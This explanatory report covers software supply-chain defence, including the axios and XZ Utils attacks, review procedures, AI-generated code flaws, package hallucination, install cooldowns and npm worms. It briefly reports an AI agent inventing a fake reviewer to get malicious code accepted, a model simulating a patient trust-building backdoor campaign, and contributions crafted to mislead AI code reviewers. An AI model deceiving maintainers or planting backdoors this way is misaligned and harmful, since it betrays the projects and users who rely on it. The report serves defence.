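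Helpdesks need stricter rules for resetting accounts. A caller may be using a cloned voice and may have found the answers to personal questions online, so neither a familiar voice nor correct answers should count as proof of identity. The helpdesk can ring back on the number in the staff record, or ask the employee's manager to confirm. For an administrator's account it should do both. It should also notify the employee at their existing addresses, so that they can object if they didn't request the reset. Some staff will stay locked out for longer, and the organisation has to accept this delay in advance or the helpdesk will make exceptions.

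The more employees a phishing campaign targets, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 100 employees receive a phishing email and each has a 5.6% chance of reporting it, as in Hydari and colleagues' study, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. One quick report can protect everyone else, provided the security team can find the related messages. That is harder when AI writes a different email for each person, but attackers still tend to reuse something. In the German experiment, the sender names would have been enough to identify the campaign.

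People report sooner when it is easy and safe. A report button in the email program is better than a form, and staff who have already clicked need to know that nobody will punish them for reporting it. They also need to know that they can delay a request while they verify it. *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (Kürtz, 2026) lists authority to act, workplace culture and time pressure among the influences on what staff do. The model synthesises existing theories and Kürtz did not test it, but the importance of these influences is hard to dispute. A junior clerk is unlikely to hold up a chief executive's request to make a verification call unless the chief executive has told staff to expect such calls.

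### How attackers deceived the axios maintainer

In March 2026, attackers deceived Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, a package for making web requests. Axios is available from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and has more than 100 million downloads a week. According to heise online's *Fake Teams Update*, the attackers probably belonged to the North Korean group UNC1069. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces much of Saayman's account.

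About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder contacted Saayman. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a Slack workspace that had channels sharing LinkedIn posts and what he later presumed were fake profiles of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers. They then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it was related to Teams and installed the update, which was malware that gave the attackers control of his computer.

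The attackers took Saayman's npm credentials and, on 31 March, published two malicious versions of axios. Community members noticed within about 40 minutes and posted warnings on the project's page, but the attackers used his account to delete them. Another project member pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions just under three hours after the first one appeared.

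People carried out this attack, and Saayman does not say whether they used AI to copy the founder's likeness. But AI could now do much of the work, including researching Saayman, creating the branding and fake profiles, and carrying on the friendly conversation. The table shows where a procedure could have stopped the attack.

| Step in the attack | Procedure that could have broken it | What could still go wrong |
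|---|---|---|
| "Founder" makes contact | Write to the company at an address from its established website | The company may not reply |
| Slack workspace full of apparent colleagues | Ask one of the listed maintainers, through an existing contact, whether they really joined | The attackers may have invited some real people |
| Update prompt during the meeting | Leave the meeting and update only through the program itself or its maker's website | The maintainer may make an exception to avoid seeming rude |
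| Malicious versions published | Require a second maintainer to approve every release | The attackers may deceive both maintainers |
| Warnings deleted | Report to npm as well as on the project's page | This shortens the attack but does not prevent it |

The rule about updates would have been the most dependable, because Saayman could have followed it without suspecting anyone. The first two checks work only if the target decides to verify a contact who seems genuine, and real founders do write to maintainers. Stricter helpdesk resets would have made no difference, since the attackers did not use a helpdesk. A passkey would probably not have helped either once they controlled his computer.

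A second approval would have protected axios users even after the malware was running, but only if nobody could publish without it. TrendAI reports that every legitimate release in the main axios series went through an automated pipeline. The attackers bypassed it because Saayman's account could also publish directly. A finance team makes the same mistake if it requires two approvals in its payment system but lets one person make transfers through the bank's website. Many packages have only one active maintainer, who cannot get a second approval and so depends more on the earlier steps.

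Saayman also helped other people by publishing how the attackers had fooled him. Help Net Security reports that Socket then learned of many other maintainers whom the same campaign had targeted. Some attackers posed as recruiters or podcast hosts, and they tricked a maintainer of Mocha, a popular testing tool, through a fake version of a video-streaming service. If the axios project had punished Saayman, he would have had good reason to leave out details that other targets needed.

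## How should code from outsiders or from AI be checked before it is accepted?

Most outsiders need a maintainer to accept their code, unlike the attackers who took over the axios maintainer's account and could publish without review. Maintainers have often decided partly by judging the contributor, but AI can now produce nearly everything that makes a contributor look serious. It is safer to ask what each part of a change does and why it is there, and to apply the same checks no matter who or what wrote it.

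### Signs of trust that are now cheap

A maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger tends to be reassured if the fix works, the explanation is clear, the account has been active for a while, and perhaps someone else has read and approved the code. These signs never proved that code was safe, but they were useful because they took skill or effort to produce, and few people would go to that much trouble to attack a small project.

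An AI agent can supply the signs of a trustworthy contributor for very little money. The agent that attacked myNetwork wrote a real bug fix and invented a reviewer to endorse it, and Socket points out that an agent can generate a contribution history too. Attackers can also put a respected developer's name on their work, because Git, the program most projects use to record changes, accepts whatever author name a contributor types in.

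*You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of projects' rules on AI, notes that AI has made contributions easier to produce but not easier to review. Some signs of a trustworthy contributor are still hard to fake, such as years of useful work on a project. But a patient attacker could fake even that before AI made it easier.

### Two years of good work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In February 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in it that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Tan's first contribution to October 2021, more than two years earlier. Tan's early patches seem harmless even in retrospect.

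From April 2022, other people emailed Lasse Collin, who ran the project, to complain that patches took too long and that it needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so someone probably invented these people to pressure him. By the end of 2022, Tan could add code to the project directly. As a co-maintainer, Tan did not need anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

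Tan put the backdoor's harmful code inside binary files, which a person can't read as text, and placed them among the project's test files. A modified build script (the instructions for turning source code into an installable program) then added the code to the finished program. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that Tan kept this script out of the public repository and included it only in the release archive that Linux distributions downloaded. Anybody reading the repository could have seen the test files, but not the script that used them.

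Only eight commits (recorded sets of changes) contained malicious code, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), and most of Tan's other activity looked like ordinary development. The developer Andres Freund found the backdoor on 28 March 2024, almost five weeks after the release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions.

Human attackers planted the XZ Utils backdoor after patiently earning the project's trust, but an AI agent could be as patient with many projects at once. GPT-6 Astra took a similar approach in AISI's simulation. A contributor's good record is therefore not a reason to review their next change less carefully.

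### A review procedure

The steps below are based on what attackers did in these cases. Nobody appears to have tested the steps together, so the argument for using them rests on how they work.

1. Judge the code and ignore the contributor's manner. Politeness, urgency and praise from other accounts say nothing about what the code does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, advise reviewers to treat everything the author controls as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests. A comment may claim that a security check exists elsewhere, and a test written by the same author may make the same false assumption.
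2. Ask why each changed file is needed. If a crash fix also edits the installer, the contributor should explain the connection or remove the edit. If the change is too large to understand, the maintainer should ask for smaller pieces or refuse it.
3. Examine build scripts and binary files first. Scripts can run during installation or testing, before anybody starts the program itself. For a binary file, the reviewer should ask how the contributor made it and try to reproduce it. If that is impossible, the project should leave the file out unless it has a trusted source for it.
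4. Run the code only in a sandbox without credentials. The sandbox should contain no saved passwords or access tokens and have no network connection unless the test needs one. Nothing suspicious happening is weak evidence of safety, because the myNetwork malware was written to stay inactive during automated checks.
5. Require a second reviewer known to the project. The project must choose this person, and they should read the code before hearing the first reviewer's opinion. The rule has to cover maintainers' own changes, or an attacker who becomes a maintainer can avoid it.
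6. Review again after any change. An approval should apply to one exact version of the code. GitHub can cancel earlier approvals automatically when a contributor adds something new. The reviewer should compare the new version with the approved one instead of relying on the contributor's summary of what changed.

Reviewers should read a project's code before opening it in their usual code editor. Microsoft (2026) found malicious repositories that ran code as soon as a developer opened the project in Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, and marked it as trusted. Reviewers can instead read the files on GitHub's website, which displays them without running them.

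A spelling correction in a help page needs only the first two steps, which take a minute. The full procedure is for changes to anything that runs, particularly code that handles sign-in, network connections or installation. A maintainer who applied every step to every change would soon start skipping steps.

The third and fifth steps would have given XZ Utils its best chance of catching the backdoor. A second reviewer could have asked how Tan made the new test files and checked the answer. The altered build script was only in the release archive, so finding it required comparing the archive with the repository. That would have been laborious because release archives normally contain files that the repository doesn't.

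XZ Utils also had only two maintainers, and one was the attacker. A project like this could ask for a reviewer from another project that depends on its code and so has a strong interest in its safety. Reviewing takes time, and many small projects will not find anyone willing to do it.

### How often AI-written code contains flaws

The same procedure should apply to code that an organisation's own developers generate with AI. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of whether such code is secure. The researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that contained each one, and asked coding agents to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. They removed code at three sizes, from single functions to large parts of a project, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code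 worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

Five of the six AI models produced working code in about 90% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and resisted the attack, at only 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. A developer who accepted the code because it worked would therefore usually have accepted the vulnerability too.

In one task, the model Kimi K3 was asked to write a feature for importing data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks and fixed an error they revealed. The feature passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploaded files with a default setting that let them trigger unintended behaviour. Two other models chose a safe version of the same tool. Kimi K3's checks all tested whether the import worked, so more of them would not have helped.

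The models did best when security was part of careful programming, such as checking that data fits into the memory set aside for it, and succeeded in 34.3% of those attempts. They succeeded in only 0.7% when security depended on withholding information that the description had not marked as private. A developer can partly fix this by stating who may see or do what, and a reviewer should check those rules first.

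The 25.1% figure does not mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is dangerous, because Wu and colleagues chose places where a real flaw had already occurred and favoured difficult ones. Much ordinary code has no comparable trap. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of files already on GitHub that developers or tools had attributed to AI. Python files had the highest rate, with 12.1% containing at least one detectable flaw. That figure better reflects everyday code, but it leaves out flaws that a scanner can't recognise.

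A third kind of test checks whether coding agents copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both versions of each pair had the same task, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safer in one than in the other. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was flawed. In a second experiment, agents completed 96 tasks writing new web applications beside unrelated ones. Flawed neighbouring applications lowered the share of secure results by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring applications.

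| Source | Models and tasks | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3; 450 tasks in seven languages | Working and secure in 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks | Every task involved a known vulnerability |
| Sun and colleagues | GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra; 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++ | 35.4 points fewer secure results beside flawed code | Few tasks, all at sites of known memory flaws |
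| Schreiber and Tippe, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* | 7,703 public files attributed to several AI tools | Detectable flaw in 12.1% of Python files | Covers only files with a visible link to AI |

### Harmless intent does not make a flaw harmless

An attacker can exploit a missing check whether the code came from a malicious person, a careless one or an AI agent. The agents in Sun and colleagues' study had no hostile instructions, and when asked to explain their flawed code, they attributed it to following existing code in 76.5% of cases. Following existing code is usually good practice because consistent code is easier to maintain, but it can also spread an old mistake. A reviewer who finds a flaw in new code should therefore search the rest of the project for the same flaw.

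A separate security check after the code is written helps. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Asking for secure code at the start helps too. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence requesting it to every task, three of the four models they retested improved by 15 to 21 points, with little change in how often the code worked. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but only 46.2% of its results were both secure and working.

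People write insecure code too, and these studies do not show that AI is worse. Neither gave human developers the same tasks, and Wu and colleagues built their tasks from flaws already found in real projects. This supports giving AI-written code the same review as human code, even when it is tempting to give it less. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and others in which developers over-trusted AI output and rated it safer than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

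People can usually explain why code they wrote works, but someone who submits an agent's output may never have understood it. Maintainers can ask the submitter for an explanation, but an AI can write that too, so maintainers still have to check it against the code.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

AI can also help to check code, as the developer Roman Imankulov found in June 2026. *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer* (Imankulov, 2026) describes how someone posing as a recruiter for a cryptocurrency start-up asked him to look at outdated components in a project. Microsoft (2026) had described this kind of fake job interview in March, noting that it exploits candidates' trust in the hiring process and the time pressure they are under.

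Imankulov suspected something was wrong, so he copied the project to a disposable rented server and had a coding agent examine it, with permission only to read and search files. The agent almost immediately flagged a file that was disguised as a set of tests but would have fetched code from the attacker's server and run it. Installing the project's components would have triggered this, and the "recruiter" kept urging him to install them. The project's whole history carried the name of a real developer who had never worked on it.

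Imankulov had looked at the same file and missed the backdoor. He told The Register, in *Python dev saved from disaster by intuition...and AI*, that he took it for "a regular sloppy file written by a sloppy developer". Long stretches of disabled code encourage a person to skim, but they hinder software much less because it can process every line. He was already suspicious, though, when he asked the agent to look for anything wrong. If the agent had missed the backdoor too, the throwaway server would still have protected his own computer.

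Results from larger samples are more mixed. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws into nine major projects, including the Firefox browser. The models got no hints about the flaws. The best model, Grok 4.6, correctly explained 78.1% of the flaws, and the worst, MiniMax M3, explained 32.5%.

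All but a few of these changes had introduced a flaw that the project accepted, so a tool that finds three-quarters of them would be a valuable addition to human review. The test leaves out the flaws that human reviewers caught, so it doesn't show that AI reviews code better than people do. The flaws were also accidental. An attacker could design a change to be harder to recognise, so detection rates may be lower for malicious code.

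Using several AI reviewers has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same flaws. All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. Multiplying their miss rates suggests that this number would have been less than one if their misses had been independent. Some flaws, particularly errors in a program's logic, are hard for every current model to find, so agreement between several AI reviewers is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent reviewers.

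An AI reviewer may also object to a dangerous change for the wrong reason. In 68% of the misses Yang and colleagues analysed, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a change let users of one project reach another project's data. The AI reviewer blocked the change, but objected to how the program displayed secret information. Fixing only that problem would have left the real flaw in place.

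Chen and colleagues ran CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 12 changes with previously undisclosed flaws. It blocked 10 of them but correctly identified the relevant flaw and supported its finding in only 4. The sample is small and the researchers' own tool selected it, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result is a good reason for maintainers to confirm the tool's diagnosis before asking for a fix, and to review the whole change again afterwards.

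Yang and colleagues also cite research from 2026 showing that the way a contributor presents a change can mislead AI security reviewers. Wes (2026), in *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer*, a newsletter on security threats, says nobody knows how often malicious content has changed an AI reviewer's verdict in practice. Wes recommends keeping AI reviewers away from secrets and from tools that can change anything, which limits the damage however often they are misled.

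For now, projects should let AI reviewers raise objections but not approve changes, because a mistaken approval may let malware into the project, while a mistaken objection only takes up some of a maintainer's time. *You can contribute if you* similarly says that AI may summarise or flag a contribution, but the decision to accept it must reflect the maintainer's own judgement. A large number of objections would still take a lot of time to check, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the models' reports were false alarms.

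### The load on maintainers

Careful review takes time, and low-quality AI submissions, which developers call "AI slop", use up a lot of it. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests whose title or label showed that maintainers considered them slop, and found 1,786. Maintainers flagged no more than a few a month until the autumn of 2025, but 342 of the flagged pull requests came from May 2026 alone.

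These pull requests came from only 76 projects, and two accounted for more than 40% of the total. This could mean the problem is concentrated in a few places, but many maintainers probably close bad submissions without labelling them. The term "slop" has also become more popular, which would raise the count even if submissions had stayed the same. The study is better evidence that some projects have a serious problem than of how common such problems are.

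The flagged changes were usually small, with a median of 37 lines, and maintainers typically closed them within three days. A small change can still need careful checking, and a busy maintainer may miss a malicious one among dozens of useless ones. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub figures showing that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. Many of those commits never needed an outside reviewer, but nothing suggests that the number of maintainers also doubled.

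### Disclosure rules, limits and vouching

Software projects have written rules on contributors' use of AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) analysed 281 policies from popular projects and well-known organisations. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code and 14.9% banned it. About two-thirds required substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and 48.8% required contributors to disclose AI use.

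Some projects go further and restrict who can submit code or how much they can submit. The maintainers of Mypy, a tool for checking Python code, say they will close mostly AI-written pull requests from new contributors that show little human input. Kilo Code asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once. PocketBase has temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone except existing collaborators. Such limits are still uncommon. Hora and colleagues found only nine policies that restricted new or outside contributors and three that capped the number of pull requests.

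Another approach is to accept contributions only from people whom someone trusted has vouched for. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto released a system for this, called Vouch, in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, explains that somebody the project trusts must vouch for new contributors, and that the project can also "denounce" people to block them. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can combine their lists, so a contributor trusted by one project may be able to start work on another.

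Vouching should reduce the number of careless submissions, but it offers little protection against a patient attacker. Lasse Collin would surely have vouched for Jia Tan. Shared lists could even make such an attack worse, because if one project mistakenly trusted an attacker, others would too. A project can use vouching to decide whose code it has time to review, but it should still review that code.

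These rules can also shut out honest newcomers. A student with no contacts in open source may have nobody to vouch for them, and a wrongly denounced contributor could be barred from several projects at once. Newcomers also do useful work that nobody can plan for. If myNetwork had blocked strangers' comments as well as their code, Sinan Can Demir could not have commented.

Honest newcomers may already be doing worse, even without a formal ban. Raskin and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects in which the share of pull requests accepted fell and one-time contributors fared worse relative to everyone else. This could reflect poorer submissions, more suspicious maintainers or both. Raskin and colleagues also found that maintainers usually gave no reason for flagging or closing a pull request, and that some of the reasons they did give amounted to "looks AI to me". Such a judgement could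 easily be unfair to someone who used AI only to improve their English.

Rules that limit the number of contributions or require discussion first seem fairer than rules based on who the contributor is. An honest newcomer can comply with a cap of three pull requests, or discuss a large change before writing it, as the Docusaurus project requires. An AI agent can also take part in that discussion, so these rules mainly protect maintainers' time. But a project that can no longer review strangers' code properly is better off reviewing less of it than lowering its standards.

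### Does a label help if an attacker can leave it off?

An attacker can leave off a label saying that AI wrote the code, and so can anyone who expects labelled contributions to face more suspicion. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of pull requests, including 1% where they did so only after a maintainer asked. The sample contains only work that maintainers disliked, so it probably understates how often careful contributors disclose AI use. It still shows that a project can't assume unlabelled code was written by a human.

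Labels can improve the review of honest contributions. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote the code can look for the mistakes agents tend to make, such as copied flaws and missing rules about who may see what. If maintainers later discover a weakness in one tool's output, they can use the labels to help find other code from that tool. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. The policies may not be the cause, since projects that adopt them may already have had more engaged maintainers.

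Labelling AI code could make unlabelled code seem safer. If a project checks declared AI code thoroughly and accepts the rest with little scrutiny, it penalises honest contributors and lets attackers avoid the check by leaving off the label. Using labels should therefore never lead a project to check unlabelled code less carefully. A disclosure rule can still save a maintainer time in a dispute, because if a contributor has clearly lied about using AI, the maintainer can close the pull request for breaking the rule without first proving that the code is malicious.

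## How can malicious packages be kept out of software builds?

A developer who reviews a stranger's pull request line by line may still install dozens of other strangers' packages without reading them, because nobody has time to read that much code. The defence therefore depends mostly on rules that software can apply to every package. The most useful low-effort rules are to fix the exact versions a project uses, stop packages from running code during installation, and wait at least a day before accepting a new release. Proof of where a package came from is less helpful than it sounds, because attackers have repeatedly obtained genuine proof for malicious code.

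### What happens during an installation

A developer, or a coding agent working for one, enters a short command with a package's name. The package manager, the program that fetches packages, then does the rest:

1. It looks up the name in a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. If the name is wrong, the developer gets whatever somebody has published under it.
2. It picks a version, often the newest one that the project's settings allow. An attacker who has taken over a real package can get in here by publishing a new version.
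3. It fetches the package's dependencies, then their dependencies, and so on. Harmful code can arrive in a package the developer has never heard of.
4. It may run install scripts, which are small programs that package authors supply to finish the set-up. These have the same access as the developer and run before anyone has started the new software.
5. When the developer later starts the program, code from any of the packages can run too.

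### Package names that AI models invent

AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who registers one of these names can infect the computer of the next person who follows the same advice. Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025 (Nesbitt, 2025, *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*).

In the main study of the problem, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024; USENIX Security 2025) used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected the install commands in each sample and asked the model which packages were needed, then compared the names with lists of real packages. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for open models. Because 13 of the 16 models were open,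 the overall figure mostly describes the open models of the time.

Many of the invented package names were predictable. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. They found that 43% of the names reappeared every time and 39% never reappeared. An attacker can find the recurring names by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

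The best models have barely improved since. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, compared with 3.59% for the best model in the earlier study. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines. Churilov also tested the models without tools, and an agent that can look up a package should make fewer mistakes. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured rates of 16% to 48% in eight of them.

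Attackers do not seem to have exploited invented package names much so far. Of the 2,282 names Churilov collected, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. He did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who registered the names to protect people. But all five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with one package. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

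Before installing a package, a developer should find the project's official website or repository and follow its link to the registry. Checking only that the package exists is not enough, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, because an attacker may already have registered a name that an AI model invented. Such a package has no established project behind it, although the attacker could build a convincing website for it.

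### The case of react-codeshift

On 14 January 2026, the researcher Eriksen registered the package name "react-codeshift" before any attacker did. Eriksen explains in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a model had apparently invented the name by combining those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared in October 2025 in a batch of 47 AI-generated "skills", files of instructions for AI agents. People copied the files without checking them, and the name was in 237 GitHub repositories by the time Eriksen registered it.

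Eriksen's npm package, react-codeshift, was empty, but it still got between one and four downloads a day after its first day. A new package that nobody uses typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, attributes the continuing downloads to AI agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but they could also have come from people who copied the same command.

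There were few potential victims, since no major project had copied the files. But an attacker would only have had to register an unclaimed name and wait. People also make this mistake without AI. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes a real database tool whose documentation told readers to run a package that nobody had published.

### Lockfiles, install scripts and mirrors

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, including the dependencies of its dependencies. Later installations fetch those same versions, so a hijacked new release does not enter the build automatically. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs says attackers exploit developers' wish to have the latest version of everything.

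A lockfile doesn't help when a team adds a package for the first time. It can also preserve a malicious version if somebody updates the lockfile while that version is available. Teams should therefore review lockfile changes as they would other outside code, and automated builds should use an install command that doesn't change the lockfile, such as `npm ci`.

Turning off install scripts removes the attacker's quickest opportunity. GitHub, which owns npm, made this the default in npm 12 in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), developers now have to explicitly allow a dependency's scripts, and also have to allow any dependency that comes from a Git repository or web address instead of the registry. The Git rule closes a gap in the older option to ignore scripts, because a Git dependency could run code during installation even with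 scripts turned off, as GitHub warned in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026).

Some packages need their install scripts, for example to compile code for a particular computer, and a developer in a hurry may allow every package's scripts. Blocking install scripts also does not affect code that runs when the program starts. In September 2026, attackers put malware into a release of dforge-mcp, a small npm package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the malware ran only when someone launched the software, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

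An organisation can gain more control by running an internal mirror, a server between its developers and the public registry that keeps copies of packages and applies the organisation's rules before supplying them. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian told IT Brew that a mirror should require one-time approval of each new dependency. This would stop an invented name such as react-codeshift, provided the person approving it checked where it came from.

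Later versions of an approved package can be malicious, so a mirror also needs a rule about new releases. The mirror may keep a malicious version after the public registry has removed it, in which case the organisation has to delete its own copy. Developers and agents can also bypass the mirror if their computers can reach the public registry directly.

Approving packages also takes time. The security company Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and nearly 350 on a developer's (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Bloom sells protection against this risk and based the figures on a few dozen organisations, so they may not be representative. Even a fraction of those installs would be a lot for one person to approve, so it makes sense to approve common packages in advance.

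### What a 24-hour wait would have stopped

A cooldown is a fixed wait before a newly published package version may be installed. The package manager or mirror checks when the version appeared and, if it is too recent, uses an older one. The wait gives people time to discover and remove a malicious release. Valadon recommends 24 to 72 hours. pnpm, an alternative to the npm program, has enforced 24 hours by default since April 2026, while npm has offered a cooldown since February but leaves it off by default, according to the technical blogger Stéphane Robert.

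A cooldown of length *W* stops a malicious version if the registry removes it within *W* of publication. The table applies a 24-hour cooldown to several cases from 2026.

| Malicious release | Time available | Stopped by a 24-hour wait? |
|---|---|---|
| axios, 31 March | Just under 3 hours | Yes |
| 42 TanStack packages, 11 May | Discovered within about 20 minutes; files downloadable for hours | Very probably |
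| 32 Red Hat packages, 1 June | Removed, but exact time unclear | Probably |
| dforge-mcp, 9 September | Latest version for 35 minutes 38 seconds | Yes, if npm removed it within a day |
| Events Channel, under an AI-invented name | Still available after people reported it | No |

Suppose a server without a lockfile builds a program every hour and always fetches the newest package versions. During the axios attack, it would have installed the malware in two or three builds. For dforge-mcp, there was about a 59% chance that a build fell within the 36-minute window. If the server had waited until new versions were 24 hours old, it would never have installed the malicious axios version, because npm removed it about 21 hours before the wait would have ended.

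Removing a malicious version matters more than publishing a clean replacement. If a maintainer publishes a clean version 36 minutes after a malicious one but leaves both on the registry, the malicious version passes a 24-hour cooldown first. It is then the newest version permitted for 36 minutes, so the cooldown has only delayed the danger. Removal can also be slow. According to the website devtake's summary of TanStack's account of the attack, npm's rules prevented immediate removal because other packages depended on the malicious versions.

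A cooldown of 72 hours, or even a month, would not have helped anyone who came across the package Events Channel after that period. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, cites it as an example of attackers exploiting an invented name, and says it was still on npm with 168,000 downloads. Requiring approval for new packages is the better defence against this kind of attack, while a cooldown mainly protects against hijacked releases of packages a project already uses.

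The table probably makes cooldowns look better than they are, because it can't include attacks that nobody has noticed. The XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for almost five weeks. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so organisations need a way to exempt urgent ones.

### Who examines the release during the wait?

One objection to cooldowns is that they work only if someone else checks the release during the wait. If everybody waited 24 hours and nobody checked, the same attack would arrive a day later.

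People other than a package's users often discover that it is malicious. Security companies scan new releases automatically, which is why even a package that nobody wants gets dozens of downloads on its first day. In the TanStack attack, outside researchers and contributors found the malware within about 20 minutes. Automatic scanning would continue even if every ordinary user waited before installing new releases.

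A cooldown still depends on someone detecting the malware before the waiting period ends. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack acknowledged the attack on its packages could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. An attacker can also write malware that does nothing for several days. If more organisations adopt cooldowns, attackers will have more reason to do this, and there will be fewer early victims to raise the alarm.

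Registries can reduce this dependence by checking a release before anyone can install it. npm's optional staged publishing holds a new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it. Since September 2026, maintainers have had to wait for a malware scan to finish before approving, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). An organisation can also use the wait to compare new versions of its most important dependencies with the old ones.

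### How the Shai-Hulud worms spread

A worm is malware that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. The first Shai-Hulud worm infected hundreds of npm packages in September 2025 through maintainers' accounts, according to ReversingLabs, the security company that reported it to npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the computer for npm publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of the developer's own packages, which spread the worm to their users.

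A stolen credential is less useful to an attacker if it expires quickly. In December 2025, after a second worm, npm withdrew publishing tokens that never expired. Maintainers who sign in now get a token that typically lasts two hours. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) argues that an attacker who tricks a maintainer into signing in on a fake page still has enough time to upload malware, which takes minutes. Maintainers could also still create 90-day tokens that bypassed two-factor authentication. GitHub began phasing out the most sensitive uses of these tokens in July.

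Trusted Publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, goes further by removing the stored token. It works like this:

1. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow (an automated job, in this case one that builds and publishes the package) may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. npm checks the statement and issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
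4. npm attaches a provenance record, a signed statement of where and how the workflow built the package.

In May 2026, a new version of the worm, "mini Shai-Hulud", spread through packages from TanStack, a group of popular web-development tools, even though TanStack used this kind of publishing. Three months earlier, the Hacker News article had predicted that the method would almost completely solve the problem if everyone used it.

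According to InfoQ, the attackers opened a pull request that seemed harmless, and TanStack's automated checks ran its code with more access than a stranger's code should have. That code left malicious files in a cache, a store of files that different workflows share to save time. When maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the release workflow loaded the files, and the malware extracted the workflow's short-lived publishing credential. Within six minutes, the malware published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

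The better defence against this kind of attack is to keep the checks on strangers' code separate from anything that can publish. Shortening the life of stored npm tokens would have made no difference, because the attackers never stole one. Refusing the pull request would not have stopped the attack either, because the code ran before anyone accepted it. From 2 December 2026, GitHub plans to have public repositories block the type of trigger the attackers used by default.

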